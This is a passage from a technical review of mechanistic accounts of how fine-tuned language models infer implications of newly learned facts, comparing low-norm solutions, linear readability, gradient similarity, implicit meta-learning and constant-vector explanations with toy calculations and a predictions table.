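A transformer stores W as two matrices, a value matrix and an output matrix, whose product is W. Theoretical studies often merge the two to simplify the mathematics, since a merged matrix can represent everything that the pair can. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 cities, with four people per city, and included the implication for only one person in each city. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorized one, with two separate matrices, could infer the implications for the other 60 people.

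The difference comes from how gradient descent chooses among the many matrices that fit the training data. A small example shows this. (It is only an illustration and does not come from the paper.) Suppose Grace Miller and John Doe both live in Tokyo, and the training data include only Grace Miller's language. Let x be the entry that links John Doe with Japanese:

| | Grace Miller | John Doe |
|---|---|---|
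| Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| Japanese | 1 | x |

Training the merged matrix leads towards a solution with a small Frobenius norm. The square of this norm is the sum of the squared entries, here 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the merged model learns nothing about John Doe's language.

Training the factorized version leads towards a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The square of this norm is

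3 + x² + 2|x − 1|,

which is smallest at x = 1. The nuclear norm is small when the columns of a matrix are multiples of one another, so John Doe ends up with the same column as Grace Miller, including the entry for Japanese.

If the training data include the languages of m people in Tokyo but not those of k others, the same calculation gives x = √(m/k), up to a maximum of 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula gives a lower bound on the margin in their full one-layer model. The margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of any wrong answer, scaled so that every training answer has a margin of at least 1. With one known language for every three unknown ones, as in their experiment with 80 people, the bound is about 0.58. Because the bound depends on the ratio of m to k and not on their size, it helps explain why four people per group were enough for the large models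 to learn an association.

The proof holds the head's attention pattern fixed and describes only the direction in which the weights point after very long training. For the factorized version, Huang and colleagues prove that this direction satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum, but they only conjecture that it is the minimum. The proof's setting also differs greatly from the fine-tuning of OLMo, which starts from pretrained weights and runs for at most 24 updates.

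The mechanism also differs from extractive structures because this model never retrieves Tokyo to find Japanese. A person's column supports both answers in parallel. Huang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, since transformers generally need at least two attention layers for multi-step inference. A one-layer model cannot show why OLMo needs first-hop facts in its early and middle layers and second-hop facts in its late ones. The one-layer model also needs some implications in its training data. Fine-tuning included none in the tests about John Doe's language and London's mayor, so the examples would have to come from pretraining.

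### Whether low-norm solutions depend on order

Huang and colleagues do not discuss the order of the training data, but their account suggests that any effect of an earlier order should disappear if a model trains for long enough on shuffled facts and implications. Their theorem is about the solution that fits a whole dataset at once, and that solution does not depend on which sentence came first.

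The theorem doesn't cover training in separate phases, but we can work through a simple version. Give each person in Tokyo a number v, and let the strengths of the answers "Tokyo" and "tiger" be c and t. The output for the fact is c·v, and the output for the implication is t·v. Each phase of training brings one of these outputs to 1 by reducing the squared error, and all the numbers start close to 0. Afterwards, the model learns the city of a new person, which sets that person's v to 1/c if c and t stay fixed. The output for the new person's animal is then t/c. With four people per city, the results are:

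| Order | c | t | Output for a new person's animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, then implications | 1.41 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Implications, then facts | 1.11 | 1.41 | 1.27 |

The correct output is 1. This model gives 0.79 with the facts first and 1.27 with the implications first, so it generalizes about equally well in both orders. In this model, facts and implications are two kinds of answer, and whichever comes second builds on the v that the first has already shaped. By contrast, the chain that represents extractive structures gave 0.8 with the facts first and 0 with the implications first.

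Low-norm solutions alone do not explain why OLMo generalized much better when it was trained on the facts before the implications. But OLMo also generalized, more weakly, in the reverse order, and the unknown mechanism there could be a vector for each person that supports both the city and the animal. Both processes might operate at once, and which is stronger might depend on the model and the learning rate. Repeating Huang and colleagues' experiments with facts and implications in separate phases would test this with little compute.

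### Which stored facts a model can build on

Feng and colleagues explain how a model uses a fact stored in a suitable form, but not which facts it stores that way. Mehri and Schütze address this question with an experiment that used arbitrary labels, such as the crab for every place in Europe. In their experiment, a linear classifier's accuracy at reading the original facts from a model's vectors predicted generalization better than the model's ability to recall them.

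The classifier's accuracy still correlated with generalization at between 0.79 and 0.86 when recall was held constant, while the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when the classifier's accuracy was held constant. Recall seems to predict generalization mainly because the relations a model recalls well also tend to be easy to read from its vectors.

The result also holds for labels other than animals. In one model, Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and substances, and the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and generalization stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The correlation also barely changed when they randomly reassigned the labels and repeated the fine-tuning.

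Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, offer a possible reason why some relations are more readable than others. They studied the same version of OLMo-7b as Feng and colleagues, along with OLMo-1b and GPT-J. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by a linear formula,

o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the vector from which the model predicts the answer, such as "trumpet". They estimated W and b from eight examples of the relation. They then used the formula to edit a subject's vector so that the model should give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar, and counted how often this worked.

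The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the pretraining text. Merullo and colleagues report that in OLMo-7b, a relation consistently became linear once its subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1b. It did not matter when in pretraining these occurrences came.

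A model can recall a relation well without storing it in this form. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7b named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. A model may be unable to build on facts like these, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this.

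The threshold applies to the average over a relation's facts, not to each fact. It therefore doesn't rule out the inference about John Doe, even though OLMo trained on his city only a few times. The pretraining data included many people together with their cities, so the relation may already have a readable form that also applies to a new person.

Frequency could also explain part of Mehri and Schütze's correlation. They controlled for how often each subject appears in a large text corpus, but not for how often it appears with its answer. The second kind of frequency may be more relevant, since in Merullo and colleagues' data it correlated with linearity at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone. Frequent joint appearances could make a relation both easier to read and easier to build on, without the first causing the second.

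Even a causal link between readability and generalization would not identify the components responsible. A classifier can read information from a vector even if the model never uses that information. Mehri and Schütze used the layer that worked best for each relation, and a good result shows only that the information is present at the subject's last token, not which MLP put it there or which later heads and MLPs turn "Europe" into "crab". To test whether the model uses the information, one could remove the directions that the classifier reads from the vector for Munich and check whether the fine-tuned model still answers "crab". To locate the components, one could then reset the fine-tuned layers block by block, as Feng and colleagues did in OLMo.

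### Two earlier accounts based on gradients

Before Feng and colleagues' paper appeared, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, had related the spread of an edited fact to the similarity of two gradients,

cos(∇P(fact), ∇P(related fact)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer and each gradient covers all the weights. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2-7b with ROME and a related method, MEMIT. The correlation between this measure and how well related answers changed reached 0.85. The measure also fits some of the errors. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models tend to answer "Syria" even when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient for "Syria" as an answer to that question is much closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" is. Qin and colleagues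 do not claim that gradient similarity causes the spread.

Gradient similarity is closely related to the informative score. One step of plain gradient descent on a fact moves the weights along that fact's gradient, so to first order, the effect on an implication is the dot product of the two gradients. This equals the sum of the informative scores of all the components. The sum doesn't show where the model stores the fact or why the gradients agree. In the chain of multiplications, the gradient of the implication with respect to a new person's stored city is d, which is 0 until the model has learned to convert Tokyo into Japanese. Gradient similarity may therefore be a result of suitable circuitry rather than an alternative explanation.

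A 2023 experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had already shown another part of the account, that earlier training can change how a model learns from later facts. They first trained Pythia 2.8B on definitions of aliases and on questions about them. One random tag marked reliable definitions, which agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that did not. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions. It answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning. They offer two explanations. The first is that the initial stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of the matching questions, and they measured closer alignment for the reliable tag. The second, selective retrieval, resembles extractive structures. In this explanation, the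 model learns to retrieve information from wherever it stores reliable definitions, and new definitions with the same tag are stored in a similar place. A linear classifier could not predict which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's activations during a question. The model is therefore unlikely to identify the tag when it answers, but it could still retrieve only from where reliable definitions are stored. The effect was as strong when the researchers trained on the data from both stages together. They did not compare facts-first with implications-first training or locate the storage in particular layers.

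### Fine-tuning that adds one constant vector

Some cases of out-of-context reasoning need only a much simpler mechanism. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with small adapters on several such tasks. In one, the model learns always to choose the risky option and then describes itself as risk-taking. In another, it learns the distances from real cities to a place with a codename and then has to identify the place, for example as Tokyo. The researchers compared the vectors that a single-layer adapter added to the model's activations at different tokens, in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that they almost always pointed along the same line. Training one such vector directly, without an adapter, worked as well or better on the tasks where the model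 generalized. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents risk-taking, or Tokyo, in a form that its existing circuits use for many purposes, and that fine-tuning only has to push the activations towards it.

This agrees with the downstream half of Feng and colleagues' account, in which pretrained circuitry processes whatever fine-tuning adds. But adding the same vector for everyone would not explain how OLMo learned where 20 people live, because a vector that only favoured certain cities would leave the mean rank at 9.5. Even in the task with a codename, the directly trained vector worked as a stored fact about one name, because Wang and colleagues added it only at the codename's tokens. An informative MLP at "Doe" does something similar, but its output must also depend on whose name it is. In the remaining task, which was to report a hidden trigger for risky behaviour,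 the model failed to generalize with either the adapter or the vector, so that task cannot show whether a constant vector is enough for more complicated cases.

### What each account predicts

Few of these researchers tried to predict the effects Feng and colleagues measured, so much of the comparison rests on inference. Italics in the table mark predictions that an account implies but its proponents do not state.

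| Account | Order of the training data | Layers | False associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive structures (Feng and colleagues) | Generalization is better if implications come after the facts or mixed with them | First-hop facts have to be in early and middle layers, second-hop facts in late ones | *The model learns them if the training implications support them* |
| Low-norm solutions (Huang and colleagues) | *Little or no advantage for putting facts first* | *No prediction, since one layer is enough* | The model learns them by the same process as true ones |
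| Linear readability (Mehri and Schütze) | *The original facts should be readable before the model trains on anything that builds on them* | *The fact should be readable at the subject's last token, but the layer can vary* | Arbitrary labels generalize if the original relation is readable |
| Gradient similarity (Qin and colleagues) | *Order matters only if it changes how similar the gradients are* | *No prediction, since the measure combines all the weights* | A new answer spreads to questions with similar gradients, even where it is wrong |
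| Implicit meta-learning (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Earlier questions and definitions affect what the model learns from later definitions | No prediction | *The model absorbs false statements more readily if they look like those from a reliable source* |
| Constant vector (Wang and colleagues) | *No prediction* | Changing one layer can be enough, and the best layer depends on the task | *The vector affects everything that uses the concept, whether or not the inference is sound* |
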